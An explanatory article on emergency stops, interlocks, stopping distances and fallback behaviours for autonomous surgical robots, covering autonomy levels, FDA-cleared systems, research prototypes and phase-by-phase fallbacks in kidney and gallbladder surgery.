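# Emergency Safeguards and Fallback Control for Autonomous Surgical Robots

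## What can surgical robots do on their own today, and what has to protect the patient?

A surgical robot has motor-driven arms that hold, guide or move instruments during an operation. Surgeons first used one in 1985, for brain biopsies. The best known today, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, reached American operating rooms in 2000. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons carried out about 3.15 million procedures with it in 2025. The da Vinci's instruments move only when a surgeon moves them. A smaller group of robots carries out a step of the operation, such as milling a thigh bone to fit an implant, while the surgeon watches, and research groups are trying the same with bowel, spleen and blood vessels. These robots can go wrong while the surgeon's hands are off the controls, so something other than the surgeon's hands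 has to protect the patient.

### The parts of the machine

Each arm of the da Vinci carries a long, thin instrument or the camera into the patient through a trocar, a tube in a small cut. The body wall keeps the shaft from moving sideways at that point, so a straight instrument can move in only four ways: it can tilt in two directions, turn about its own axis, and slide in or out. The arm has to pivot exactly at that point, or the shaft drags on the body wall.

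The robot's instruments have jaws, scissors or a needle holder at the tip. Many also deliver energy. An electrosurgical tip passes a current through tissue, heating it until it is cut or sealed. Energy delivery needs its own safeguard because an instrument that has stopped moving can still burn what it touches.

The camera feeds a display at the console, where the surgeon works hand controls and pedals. Control software turns the surgeon's hand movements into joint movements of the arms and filters out tremor. The surgeon is physically apart from the patient and, on early models at least, could not see the bedside (Kuzmych, Lococo and colleagues, 2026, *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*). An assistant therefore stands next to the patient to help with the instruments, and on those early models also fired the stapler that closes and cuts large vessels.

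Robots that operate on bone look different. The mBôs, a knee-replacement robot from the American firm Monogram, has a single arm with a saw at its end, mounted on a stabilised cart, as well as an infrared tracker, a foot pedal and a touchscreen, according to the regulatory summary that the consultancy Innolitics reproduces.

### Steering and supervising

In teleoperation, the surgeon steers every movement of the instruments from a console, nearby or remote. In supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a step itself while a surgeon watches and can intervene. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) places shared control between the two. For example, with the Mako, a robotic arm for joint replacement, the surgeon moves the cutting tool and the arm holds it back at the edge of the planned region.

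A surgeon's distance from the patient is separate from the robot's autonomy. In July 2026, humanoid robots operated on pigs for the first time (ABC News, *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time*, 2026). Despite its title, *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026) explains that human surgeons controlled the robots remotely throughout.

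Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, also separate "automatic" from "autonomous" behaviour. An automatic machine follows a predictable course, makes small corrections, and fails when conditions vary too much, while an autonomous one makes a new plan when conditions change. A safety monitor can raise an alarm whenever an automatic machine departs from its course. When an autonomous machine changes course, the monitor has to assess whether the new plan is a good one, which is much harder.

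### Levels of autonomy, 0 to 5

A level of autonomy is a grade for how much of a surgical task the robot plans and carries out itself. Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed the usual six-step scale in *Science Robotics* in 2017, adapting it from the one for self-driving cars. Attanasio and colleagues define its lower steps in detail. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), Lee, Baker and colleagues applied a version without level 0 to every robot they found on the American market. *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, grades more generously than either.

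| Level | What the robot does | Example | Who grades it so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Moves only as the surgeon steers | da Vinci | Attanasio and colleagues |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or restrains the surgeon's hand, never takes over | Mako | Attanasio and colleagues |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out one preset task | AquaBeam, a waterjet that removes prostate tissue | Lee and colleagues |
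| 3, conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the individual patient and carries it out once the surgeon approves | TSolution One, which mills bone | Lee and colleagues |
| 4, high autonomy | Plans and carries out a sequence of tasks, replanning if necessary | Laser eye surgery, a disputed case | *Surgery 4.0* |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs the whole operation with no surgeon involved | None | |

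Published papers differ by a whole level in how they grade the autonomy of similar surgical robots. Attanasio and colleagues put the da Vinci at level 0, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* still put most commercial systems at that level in January 2026, while Lee and colleagues start such robots at level 1. Lee and colleagues grade robotic bone milling at level 3, but *Surgery 4.0* grades it at level 4, even though the surgeon approves the plan beforehand and supervises the cutting. The names of the levels also vary. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* calls level 3 "supervised autonomy", a phrase that fits levels 2 and 4 just as well.

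The same article describes a more detailed scheme from an International Electrotechnical Commission technical report (IEC/TR 60601-4-1), which divides autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring. On the TSolution One, the software generates a cutting plan, the surgeon accepts it, the arm executes it, and the surgeon monitors by watching the screen and the cutting tool. On the da Vinci, the surgeon does all four. This scheme is probably more useful than a level number for deciding how to protect the patient, because it shows which functions a human still performs. Lee and colleagues object, however, that it neglects how surgeon and robot interact. They also concede that a level does not measure risk, which depends on the procedure. For example, a level 3 robot that harvests hair follicles can do far less damage than a level 2 waterjet inside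 the prostate.

### What American regulators have cleared

Lee and colleagues searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases for surgical robots cleared between 2015 and December 2023, and identified 49 from 37,981 records. Forty-two (86%) were at level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3; none was higher. One researcher did the screening, so a second might have judged some robots differently. Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data, including all three at level 3.

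The three most autonomous surgical robots on the American market were the TSolution One (first cleared in 2015), the ARTAS iX for hair transplants (2011), and the iSR'obot Mona Lisa (2011), which proposes a prostate biopsy plan and positions the needle guide. None of them dissects a soft organ, and none was among the newest robots. The trend towards autonomy that Lee and colleagues describe comes mainly from level 2 robots. The AquaBeam and the Senhance, a laparoscopic robot with automatic camera control, arrived in 2017, and the TMINI, a hand-held knee tool that compensates for the surgeon's hand movement, followed in 2023.

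The count is now three years old. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, which covers a December 2026 meeting, puts the number of authorised robotic systems above 50. One addition is the mBôs, which the FDA cleared in March 2025. The agency also cleared a new version of the Mako's total-knee application on 25 February 2026, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). Zimmer Biomet, which now owns the mBôs, calls it "semi-autonomous" in *Three Things You Won't Want to Miss*. That term does not correspond to a fixed level of autonomy. In Fan, Wang and colleagues' *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty* (2025), it means that the surgeon physically moves the tool together with the robot, but a manufacturer may mean something else by it.

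### Where autonomy stands in late 2026

In routine care, surgeons still run the operation, according to both Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, and the specialist reviews. Most established spine robots, for example, hold a guide in position while the surgeon drills and places the screw, according to *Robot-assisted spinal surgery*. The exceptions are narrow tasks, chiefly bone milling, in which the robot follows a plan the surgeon has approved. Bone suits automation because it is stiff, so a plan drawn on a scan still fits during surgery. Bowel and liver are harder to automate because they shift and deform as soon as an instrument touches them.

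A few systems have reached first trials on people. Fierce Biotech's *Zimmer Biomet inks $177M deal for Monogram and its hands-free orthopedic robot* reports that Monogram got permission in India to test a fully autonomous version of its knee robot. MedTech Dive later reported the autonomous version's first use on a living person. Monogram's founder called the operation "flawless", but this is the founder's own account of a single case. MedTech Dive reports that Zimmer Biomet nonetheless told investors it plans to launch the fully autonomous version in late 2027 or early 2028. In Shanghai, Liang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested automatic repair of the aorta on four patients (*Unleashing the Potential*). *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a dental robot that drills and places implants on its own while an infrared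 camera tracks small movements of the patient's head.

Experiments on live animals have gone further with soft-tissue surgery. *From the operating room to the cloud* reports that in 2016 the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitched pig bowel under supervision, with suture lines more consistent than those sewn by hand. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) describes a robot with a more limited role, which kept the camera on the instruments in a live pig while the surgeon operated by hand.

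Yee and colleagues tried to automate most of an operation. They fixed sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits, and trained a learned controller, a program that turns camera images and instrument positions into movements. Two robot arms run by this controller then operated on four more rabbits, with live cutting current, and completed the removal in three. The surgeon had to tell the robot by keypress which phase of the operation it was in, because the software meant to recognise the phase from the video failed with the camera used in those operations. The team therefore does not claim full autonomy.

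The largest body of work uses models, cadavers and removed organs. *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (Fan, Eagleson and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that suctioned fluid and cauterized seven injuries on removed spleens. It treated 82.9% of the bleeding surface on average. Other groups have automated clipping and cutting vessels in gallbladder removal, removing bone from the spine in cadavers, and, in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), removing part of a kidney.

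These experiments show that a robot can do the task, but they provide little evidence about how often it will fail. A robot that failed in half of all operations would still have a one-in-sixteen chance of completing four in a row without a failure. Emergency safeguards exist to handle rare faults, which are unlikely to appear in so few operations.

The US government is funding a much larger step through the Autonomous Interventions and Robotics programme, run by the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). ARPA-H named seven teams on 12 August 2026, according to Endovascular Today (2026), with up to $175.3 million in funding over five years. The main target is stroke, which can be treated by thrombectomy, where a specialist threads a catheter through the arteries and pulls a clot out of the brain. ARPA-H states that only about 12% of patients who need thrombectomy get it, and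 that half of Americans live more than an hour from an advanced centre.

Siemens Healthineers, Philips, Magnendo and the University of California, San Diego, are each building a robot to travel through the blood vessels. The software company Kitware will supply a simulated test bed for all four. Siemens Healthineers (2026) reports that its share is up to $31.1 million. The two remaining teams are developing microbots, tiny devices that work inside the body. Stanford University is developing a magnetic spiral that breaks up and extracts clots. The University of California, Berkeley, is developing a crawling robot, about the size of a small pen cap, to take samples from the sinuses and relieve pressure in the brain. Each team has two milestones, neither of which involves living patients. At 24 months, it has to show autonomous functions on a bench or biological model, and at 60 months, a fully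 autonomous intervention in realistic models, animals or human cadavers.

In *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) see little need to automate a whole procedure. They would automate the hard part of a thrombectomy, steering through the vessels, and leave the puncture of the artery to local staff. Their remote system would pause when it detected a fault, and local staff would need training in how and when to step in. Safety would then depend heavily on people who, almost by definition, cannot do the whole operation themselves.

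### The layers of protection

Robots need safeguards even at level 0. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes a teleoperated gallbladder operation on a pig in which feedback from the patient-side robot stalled for 3.7 minutes and the team had to restart the software. An autonomous robot can also fail by continuing to move smoothly but incorrectly. The safeguards against both kinds of failure are layered and act roughly in the following order.

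The first safeguards are limits on motion, which apply before anything has gone wrong. They cap speed or force, or confine the tool to a permitted region, as the Mako does. Yee and colleagues limited their robot to 50 millimetres per second, although the surgeon's recorded movements reached 110. They also required five conditions before the cutting current could turn on: a strong enough signal from the controller, two requests in a row, closed jaws, an armed system and an operator's interlock. A region limit depends on an accurate map, however. If the software has misplaced the bone, the robot can cut in the wrong spot without crossing any boundary.

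A runtime monitor is software or hardware that checks the robot during the operation and can limit or stop it. It may compare the measured position of an arm with the commanded one, or check that the tracker still has the bone in view. Monitors are meant to catch faults that fixed limits miss.

The robot can trigger a protective stop itself when a monitored limit is crossed. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a dedicated control, and the stop holds until someone deliberately resets it. In their review of knee robots, Fan and colleagues describe how ROBODOC, an early bone-milling robot, relies on the surgeon to press such a button in an unexpected situation. Engineers also classify stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts power at once, a category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts power, and a category 2 stop brings it to a controlled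 halt with the power still on.

A fallback is what the robot does instead of its planned action after a fault, such as holding still, withdrawing or handing over control. The aim is a safe state, a condition of the robot and patient in which waiting adds no unacceptable risk for a stated time. The time limit is essential because a pause that is harmless when a saw is clear of the bone may be dangerous when a vessel is half sealed. If stopping a function would be unsafe, that function must be fail-operational, meaning it can keep working after a fault.

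Takeover is the transfer of control from the robot to the surgeon during an operation. The surgeon has to understand what the robot was doing and continue from there, which takes more than pressing a button. *The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, argues that for every automated function, the handover plan, the failure modes and who has the right to override it should be declared in advance.

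The last layer of protection is conversion, in which the team stops using the robot and finishes by hand, with keyhole instruments or through an open incision. Staff must first undock the robot by removing its instruments from the patient and moving the arms away. How long that takes depends partly on the set-up. Kuzmych and colleagues report that surgeons who work through a single cut in the chest can undock and convert quickly, whereas the usual arrangement with several ports requires removing multiple trocars and repositioning the patient. Most of that evidence, however, comes from the pioneers of the single-cut technique. Conversion also requires someone in the room who can do the operation without the robot. The hospitals that ARPA-H wants to reach may have no such person, and the patient might instead need to be transferred by ambulance or helicopter.

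## What happens when someone presses the emergency stop?

On many robots, pressing the emergency stop breaks an electrical circuit. The motors can run only while current flows around that circuit, so the button works even if the robot's software has crashed. Depending on the robot's design, the arms then either lose power and rely on brakes or keep their motors on and hold their position.

### From the button to a standstill

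The da Vinci Research Kit, which gives laboratories open control of retired da Vinci arms, has a simple version of this circuit. dVRK's *E-Stop*, the project's wiring guide, describes a single loop of wire that runs through the stop button and every controller box. Inside each box, the loop also passes through two relays, switches that the computer can open. Another relay connects the motors' power supply and needs 12 volts from the loop to stay closed. When someone presses the button, the loop opens, that relay loses its voltage, and every box's motors lose power. The computer can cause the same stop by opening one of its own relays. The design's main advantage is that a broken cable also opens the loop, so the most likely wiring faults stop the robot instead of disabling the button.

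The wiring can still go wrong in other ways. One generation of controller boxes had two identical sockets, and a cable plugged in backwards bypassed some of the relays. The robot might then run normally, with the fault unnoticed until the computer tried to use one of those relays to cut the power.

Industrial safety circuits use duplication to guard against hidden faults like this. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens reference design for ordinary machines. An input module detects the press and cross-checks its signals, a fail-safe controller triggers the stop, and two heavy-duty switches cut the power, so the stop still works if one switch sticks. Siemens's figures for the input module and controller add up to about six dangerous failures per billion hours. The person who has to press the button is much less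 reliable than these electronics.

Cutting the power alone does not hold an arm still, so many robots also have brakes. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes the RAVEN II, a teleoperated research robot in which a separate safety processor controls the brakes. Pressing the stop button puts both this processor and the main control software into a stopped state. The software must also send the processor a regular "still alive" signal, and if the signal stops, a watchdog timer stops the robot even if no one presses the button. The robot starts up in the stopped state, with its brakes on.

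The robot must then stay stopped. The TSolution One, the bone-milling robot, has a "mechanically latched Stop Button" on its pendant, a control unit on a cable, according to the regulatory file in Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019). This button stays down until someone releases it. Releasing it should not restart the robot, because that could set an arm moving inside the patient. Designers therefore require a second, separate action. For example, in Ding and colleagues' test cell, the operator has to release the button and then acknowledge the stop on a screen.

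When a teleoperated robot is reset after a stop, the surgeon looks at the tissue and carries on. An autonomous robot that resumed its old path would be following a plan made before the interruption, and soft tissue may have moved since. Resetting an autonomous robot should therefore lead to a new image and a new plan.

### What the arm does inside the patient

A category 0 stop cuts power at once, so an arm that needs its motors to stay up can sag. For example, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the da Vinci Si's instrument arms rely less on counterweights than the previous generation's did, so the first three joints need more motor power. They give 2 amps as the current a joint motor draws just to hold its position. Without that current, a brake or something else has to carry the load. Even a small sag matters because the instrument pivots where it passes through the body wall, so if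 the outer end drops, the tip inside the patient swings up.

Cutting a robot's power can also shut down its sensors and control computer along with its motors. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a non-surgical telepresence robot whose stop button does this by disconnecting the battery. In an operating room, a stop like that could black out the camera picture just when the team needed to see what had happened.

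In a category 1 stop, the arm slows to a standstill under control before it loses power, so the brakes only have to hold it in place. Universal Robots, whose industrial arms appear in many surgical research systems, uses this category for the red button on its robots. It also offers a category 2 stop, which it calls a "safeguard stop", in which the motors stay on and the robot checks that it stays still. An external device, such as a light curtain around a factory robot, usually triggers this stop, and the installer can choose an automatic or manual restart.

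In *ARTS*, Ge, Kim and colleagues (2026) connected a human-operated button to that safeguard input. ARTS is a research platform for keyhole surgery that other laboratories can build from about $137,000 in parts. Two of its arms hold da Vinci instruments, and a third holds the camera. The button is at a supervisor's station, separate from the surgeon's console. Pressing it signals all three arm controllers at once through a safety relay, without involving the control software. The arms make a controlled stop and hold their pose until someone performs a separate reset. In tests, a held tool drifted by no more than 0.014 millimetres.

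This is probably the best first response when an arm has an instrument inside a patient, but it depends on the motors and their controllers, which may be what failed. ARTS therefore puts a second emergency stop, which cuts the arm's power, on each arm's own control tablet.

The commercial da Vinci Si has a similar pair of buttons, according to a draft of its user manual (Intuitive Surgical, 2014). After someone presses the red Emergency Stop, the instruments and camera stay in their last commanded position. Closed jaws stay closed but may grip less firmly, so a needle or a clamped vessel could slip. The button stays lit until someone presses "Recover" on a touchscreen.

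A second button, Emergency Power Off, is on the back of the cart that carries the arms. It cuts all power to the cart, and the team must then restart the system. Before restarting, they must take out every instrument, although the camera can stay in. If they cannot safely remove an instrument, Intuitive Surgical tells them to watch its arm closely in case it moves. The surgeon's viewer has no picture during the restart.

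After any of these stops, staff may need to move an arm out of the way by hand. The telepresence robot has a second, milder stop for this purpose. Its motors hold the arm in place until someone presses a button on the arm to let it move freely. On the da Vinci Si, the buttons that release an arm for positioning still work after a fault, and if all power is gone, staff can push the arms against their resistance. Staff need a special release tool to open jaws that have closed on tissue. If the robot is still working, they have to press Emergency Stop before using the tool, or the instrument may move unexpectedly.

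### Why cutting energy needs its own shut-off

An emergency stop that freezes the arm but leaves the current to the cutting electrode on could make a burn worse, because the electrode would keep heating one spot instead of spreading its heat along the cut.

In teleoperation, the surgeon usually has a foot on the energy pedal and can stop the current by lifting it. During an autonomous step, software may have turned the current on, and the surgeon may not have a foot on the pedal. On ARTS, either the surgeon's pedals or the software can switch the electrosurgical generator, but the supervisor's stop button does not shut it down. An emergency during cutting may therefore require someone to press the stop button and separately turn off the generator at its own power switch.

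Generators also have some built-in protection. According to Intuitive's *DAVINCI XP User Manual*, the generator for one da Vinci model interrupts the energy when it detects a short circuit between an instrument's two electrodes. The team sees a message on the screens and hears error tones at both the console and the patient's side. This protects against an electrical fault, but it would not help if the robot were cutting the wrong tissue, because the current would be normal.

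A single button could both hold the arms in place and turn off the energy. The main objection is that an interrupted seal may leave a vessel bleeding, one of several situations in which stopping can harm the patient. Turning off the energy still seems the better default during cutting, because a surgeon can reapply current but cannot undo a burn.

### Four interlocks on a kidney robot

The robot in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* combines several of these ideas. One of its two industrial arms carries a depth camera and a cutting electrode, and the other lifts the tumour with a vacuum gripper. After each cut it takes a new image, works out where the hidden tumour now lies, and plans the next cut. It removed eight tumours from gel kidneys moulded from patients' scans, using 77 cuts, without cutting into any of the tumours. The plan was to leave 6 millimetres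 of healthy tissue around each one. Four interlocks protected the "patient":

1. An assistant controls a setting on the arms' control tablet and the cable that connects the cutting tool to the generator. Turning the setting off makes the arms reject all outside commands and hold their tools still. Unplugging the cable ends the cutting current immediately. Both are as fast as the assistant's hands.
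2. The supervisor can shut down the motion program from the computer. A watchdog in the arm's driver then applies a controlled stop within one control cycle, which is 0.002 seconds for the cutting arm and 0.008 seconds for the gripping arm. This works at a lower level than the planning software, so the robot does not have to reach a convenient point in its plan first.
3. Speed limits apply all the time and so have no response time. The tools can move at 2 millimetres per second in tissue, 5 near tissue, and 60 in free space.
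4. The supervisor sees every cutting plan on a screen and must approve it before the cutting arm moves. A rejection sends the robot back to take another image. This check has no response time either, because it comes before the movement.

The times for the second interlock are short, but they cover only the delay before the stop begins. The arm then needs time to slow down. The supervisor also has to shut down a program at a computer, which probably takes longer than pressing a large red button.

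The generator on this robot had no software control, so a person turned it on by hand. Pulling out a cable is a crude way to stop the current, but no software fault can prevent it. But it requires someone to stand beside the cable throughout the operation, which would be hard to justify in a working hospital.

### How far the tool travels before it stops

The distance a tool covers between the start of an error and a standstill is roughly

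d = v(t_notice + t_press + t_system) + v²/(2a)

Here v is the tool's speed, t_notice is the time the supervisor takes to recognise the error, t_press is the time to reach and press the button, and t_system is the delay before braking starts. The last term is the braking distance, where a is the deceleration.

At the kidney robot's cutting speed of 2 millimetres per second, the braking distance is negligible. If the tool heads straight for the tumour across a 6-millimetre margin, the supervisor and the system together have 3 seconds (6 ÷ 2) to stop it, the same figure the robot's designers give. At 20 millimetres per second, they would have 0.3 seconds.

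The machine's response takes up part of that time. To measure it, Ge and colleagues pressed the ARTS button ten times at each of several speeds. The tool travelled another 0.72 millimetres when moving at 10 millimetres per second, 1.46 at 20, and 7.76 at 100. At its original speed, the tool would cover each of these distances in a little over 0.07 seconds. The distances fit the formula well with a system delay of 0.071 seconds and a deceleration of about 8 metres per second squared, although a fixed slowing-down period would fit nearly as well. The measurements came from the arm controller's report, so they may leave out a small delay in the relay before it.

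The table applies the ARTS results to a 6-millimetre margin. The stopping distances at 2 and 50 millimetres per second are estimates from the formula, and the others are measurements.

| Tool speed | Time to cross 6 mm | Travel after the press | Time left to notice and press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm/s | 3.0 s | about 0.14 mm | 2.9 s |
| 10 mm/s | 0.60 s | 0.72 mm | 0.53 s |
| 20 mm/s | 0.30 s | 1.46 mm | 0.23 s |
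| 50 mm/s | 0.12 s | about 3.7 mm | 0.05 s |
| 100 mm/s | 0.06 s | 7.76 mm | none |

At 20 millimetres per second, the supervisor has about as long as people need to react to a light they are expecting, but recognising a bad cut takes more thought. Yee and colleagues capped their appendix-removing robot at 50 millimetres per second, a speed at which a human-operated stop could not protect a margin of this size. At 100 millimetres per second, the tool would cross the margin even if the supervisor pressed the button the instant the error began. Whether a person can stop the robot in time depends on the speed limit, and a better button would barely change these results.

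Even the 3-second estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the full margin is still there when the error starts. In the eight successful operations, the closest point of the cut surface was on average 2.17 millimetres from the tumour. From there, a tool turning towards the tumour would reach it in about one second. Experiments with human supervisors would be needed to show whether they can react that fast in practice.

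Slow movement also has a drawback. The kidney robot took about 12 minutes per tumour, while a surgeon took under 4 minutes on the same kind of gel kidney. Some of the difference came from moving the arm back and forth between imaging and cutting. In a real operation, surgeons often clamp the kidney's blood supply while they remove the tumour, so extra minutes can damage the kidney they are trying to save.

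### Who should hold the button?

In bone milling, deciding who should press the emergency stop is fairly simple. Fan and colleagues assign the stop on ROBODOC to the surgeon, who stands at the table with no instrument to steer. The decision is harder in soft-tissue surgery with several arms, because nobody sees everything.

The surgeon at the console has the best view of the tissue and is the most likely to recognise a wrong cut, but while looking into the viewer may not see an arm pressing on the patient's body or about to hit the assistant. The bedside assistant sees the arms and can pull out an instrument, but often has both hands occupied. A circulating nurse has free hands and can reach the generator or the back of a cart without breaking sterility, but is the least likely of the three to know whether a movement is wrong.

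A hospital can use more than one emergency stop. In a loop like the research kit's, any number of buttons can be connected to the same wire, and pressing any one stops every arm. The telepresence robot has two stops for the operator and the same two for people near the robot. The kidney team put the supervisor in charge of the motion halt and the assistant in charge of the cutting tool's cable. That arrangement works only if the two communicate well, because the motion halt alone leaves the electrode live.

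More buttons mean more accidental presses. The harm from an accidental press depends mostly on what the button does. The delay is usually a few seconds if the arms hold their position and the team can resume after a reset, but if the press cuts all power, the team may have to remove every instrument and restart. It therefore makes sense to put the holding stop within easy reach and the power cut somewhere awkward, as on the da Vinci Si. People probably also press the button sooner when recovery is quick, since a supervisor who expects a long restart has a reason to wait.

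Another option is a control that the surgeon has to hold down for the robot to move. The RAVEN II has a foot pedal that works this way, and lifting the foot engages the brakes. A surgeon could use a similar pedal to supervise an autonomous step. Letting go takes less time than finding a button, and the robot would stop if the surgeon collapsed or walked away. But a foot may slip off during a delicate cut, and a startled person may press down harder.

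ARTS has a related safeguard for teleoperation. The pedal that connects the surgeon's hands to the instruments works only while a sensor detects the surgeon's head in the viewer. Ge and colleagues noticed a delay before the sensor registers that the surgeon has left, during which the instrument can still move. They have not yet measured the delay.

### What a stop button cannot prevent

Safety engineers treat an emergency stop as a backup. In Ding and colleagues' factory cell, the main protection is a light curtain that stops the robot automatically when someone steps into its workspace, and the emergency stop button is secondary. Surgical robots cannot use a light curtain in the same way because they have to touch the patient. Their equivalents are motion limits, automatic monitors and checks on the plan, all of which can work before a person notices a problem.

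The kidney experiments included a simpler version of the robot, which took one image at the start and never updated it. A human supervised all four trials and could halt its motion at any time. The supervisor did so once, preventing a collision when the electrode came too close to the vacuum gripper. In the other three trials, the robot cut into the tumour and nobody stopped it. The supervisor probably could not see the mistake because the tumour lay behind other tissue.

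With the full system, the supervisor never needed to halt the robot in eight operations but asked for a new plan 20 times because the anatomy on the screen clearly differed from what the supervisor could see. Usually, the software had confused the kidney with its background. The experiment was small, and gel kidneys do not bleed or move with breathing. Still, the supervisor was far more useful when checking a plan while the arm was at rest than when watching for an error while it moved.

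## When is stopping dangerous, and what should the robot do instead?

Stopping is dangerous when the robot is partway through something the patient depends on. A halt prevents further wrong movements, but it can leave an action half-finished while the patient continues to bleed, breathe and use oxygen. The right response depends on the phase of the operation and which parts of the robot still work.

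### How a motionless robot can injure someone

A robot can stop without harm just before or just after it closes a metal clip on an artery. If it stops partway, the clip may be tight enough to damage the artery but too loose to hold back the blood, and it can slip off. Stopping with a curved needle halfway through a vessel wall is also dangerous. The needle partly plugs the hole it made, but the vessel pulses while the needle stays still, which can tear the hole wider.

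Breathing causes trouble too, because the diaphragm pushes the liver and kidneys up and down. An instrument that stays rigid while it grips one of these organs pulls on it with every breath. If both the arm and the tissue behave like springs, the force is roughly

F = x · (k_arm · k_tissue) / (k_arm + k_tissue)

Here x is how far the organ moves, and each k is a stiffness. If the tissue has a stiffness of 0.5 newtons per millimetre and the organ moves 10 millimetres, a perfectly rigid arm would pull with 5 newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water. An arm with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per millimetre would pull with 0.8 newtons. A cough or a tilt of the operating table can cause a larger and more sudden movement.

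### A safe state can expire

If a robot freezes while removing a kidney tumour, with the artery clamped to limit bleeding, the kidney gets no fresh blood. The scene still looks safe because nothing is moving or bleeding.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled ten studies covering 4,993 patients in *The impact of warm ischemia time on short-term renal function* and concluded that clamping for more than 25 to 30 minutes can damage the kidney. This is a sensible working limit, but the risk does not jump suddenly at 25 minutes, and individual studies put the threshold anywhere from 10 to 45 minutes. *A clinical study of minimal blood flow clamping* cites an estimate that the risk of acute kidney failure rises by about 5% with each extra minute. The tolerable time also depends on how well the kidney worked beforehand and whether the surgeon cools it, according to *Indocyanine-Green-Guided Partial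 Nephrectomy*.

Some urologists think that clamping time matters less than this. *Renal functional outcomes after minimally invasive partial nephrectomy, single‐surgeon experience* cites recent studies in which the amount of healthy tissue left behind had more effect. The kidney cancer guideline from the European Association of Urology, EAU (2026), describes a randomised trial in which patients with two kidneys and normal function had not benefited from avoiding the clamp six months later. But surgeons clamped 40% of the patients assigned to go without, which would have hidden some of any difference. The trial also provides little evidence about a clamp that stays on far longer than planned because a robot has failed.

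For a robot, the practical requirement is

time already clamped + time to diagnose the fault + time to take over + time to finish ≤ limit

*Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese randomised trial, reports a median clamping time of 16 minutes when surgeons operated remotely and 20 minutes when they operated on site. With a 25-minute limit, a typical operation has 5 to 9 minutes to spare. If the gel-kidney robot failed in a clamped kidney after its usual 12 minutes or so, and the surgeon needed another 10 minutes to sew the kidney closed, the team would have about 3 minutes to work out what had gone wrong and take over.

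A robot that operates on a clamped organ should therefore run a timer and warn the team while they still have time to finish by hand. Removing the clamp stops the timer, but it also sends blood into vessels the robot has just cut, so someone has to be ready to control the bleeding.

### Eight fallbacks and when to use them

The possible fallbacks run roughly from the least to the most disruptive:

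1. Slow down if the robot still works but has become less certain of what it sees, for example because smoke is clouding the camera. This gives the supervisor more time but does not correct a bad plan.
2. Hold still if the tip is clear of moving tissue, or if it is steadily supporting something, and the motors or brakes can keep it there.
3. Hold with compliance if the tip is touching tissue that moves. The motors then let the arm yield like a soft spring, which requires working motors and a reliable estimate of force. An arm that is lifting something heavy may sag.
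4. Finish the smallest safe unit of action if stopping halfway is worse than finishing, and if the fault casts no doubt on the action itself. The unit ends at the first point where the robot can safely wait. Closing a clip is one unit, and cutting the vessel beside it is another.
5. Withdraw along the path the instrument came in by if the jaws are empty, the cutting current is off and the path is still clear.
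6. Release the tissue if the grip is doing harm and nothing depends on it. Jaws that are holding a bleeding vessel shut have to stay closed.
7. Hand over if a surgeon is ready, can see the tissue and has a working instrument. This takes time, so the robot usually needs another fallback in the meantime.
8. Cut the power if the motors or their controller are the danger, as when an arm moves against its commands, and if the brakes will hold the arm.

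The fault may have ruled out some of the options on this list, so the robot cannot simply try them in order. Withdrawing is risky without a camera picture, and an arm with a failed motor can neither yield nor finish placing a clip.

The cause of the fault matters as much as the phase. If a motor starts to overheat while the robot is clipping the correct artery, the robot should finish the clip. If a monitor instead warns that the "artery" may be the main bile duct, the robot should open the jaws, because finishing would make the error worse. A robot that cannot tell these cases apart should hold still and alert the surgeon.

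*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft from the company Wybe Labs, separates withdrawing a robot's authority from physically stopping it. The idea suits surgery well, though it was not developed for it. After a fault, the robot could immediately lose permission to begin anything new but keep permission to finish closing a clip.

### Gallbladder removal, phase by phase

The right fallback can change several times during one operation. The table below assumes that one arm lifts the gallbladder while another cuts and clips, and that the motors and camera still work after the fault. The choices come from reasoning about the anatomy, so surgeons would need to review and test them before use.

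| Phase | Fallback | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting the gallbladder | Hold with slight compliance | Breathing moves the liver against the instrument, but letting go would lose the view |
| Freeing the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder | Turn off the current and back the working tip away a few millimetres, while the other arm keeps lifting | The main bile duct is close by, and nothing here needs finishing |
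| Clipping and cutting the duct and artery | Finish a clip that has started to close, then hold. Stop a cut immediately | A half-closed clip can slip. A half-cut vessel with secure clips on both sides should not bleed, and nobody can undo a cut |
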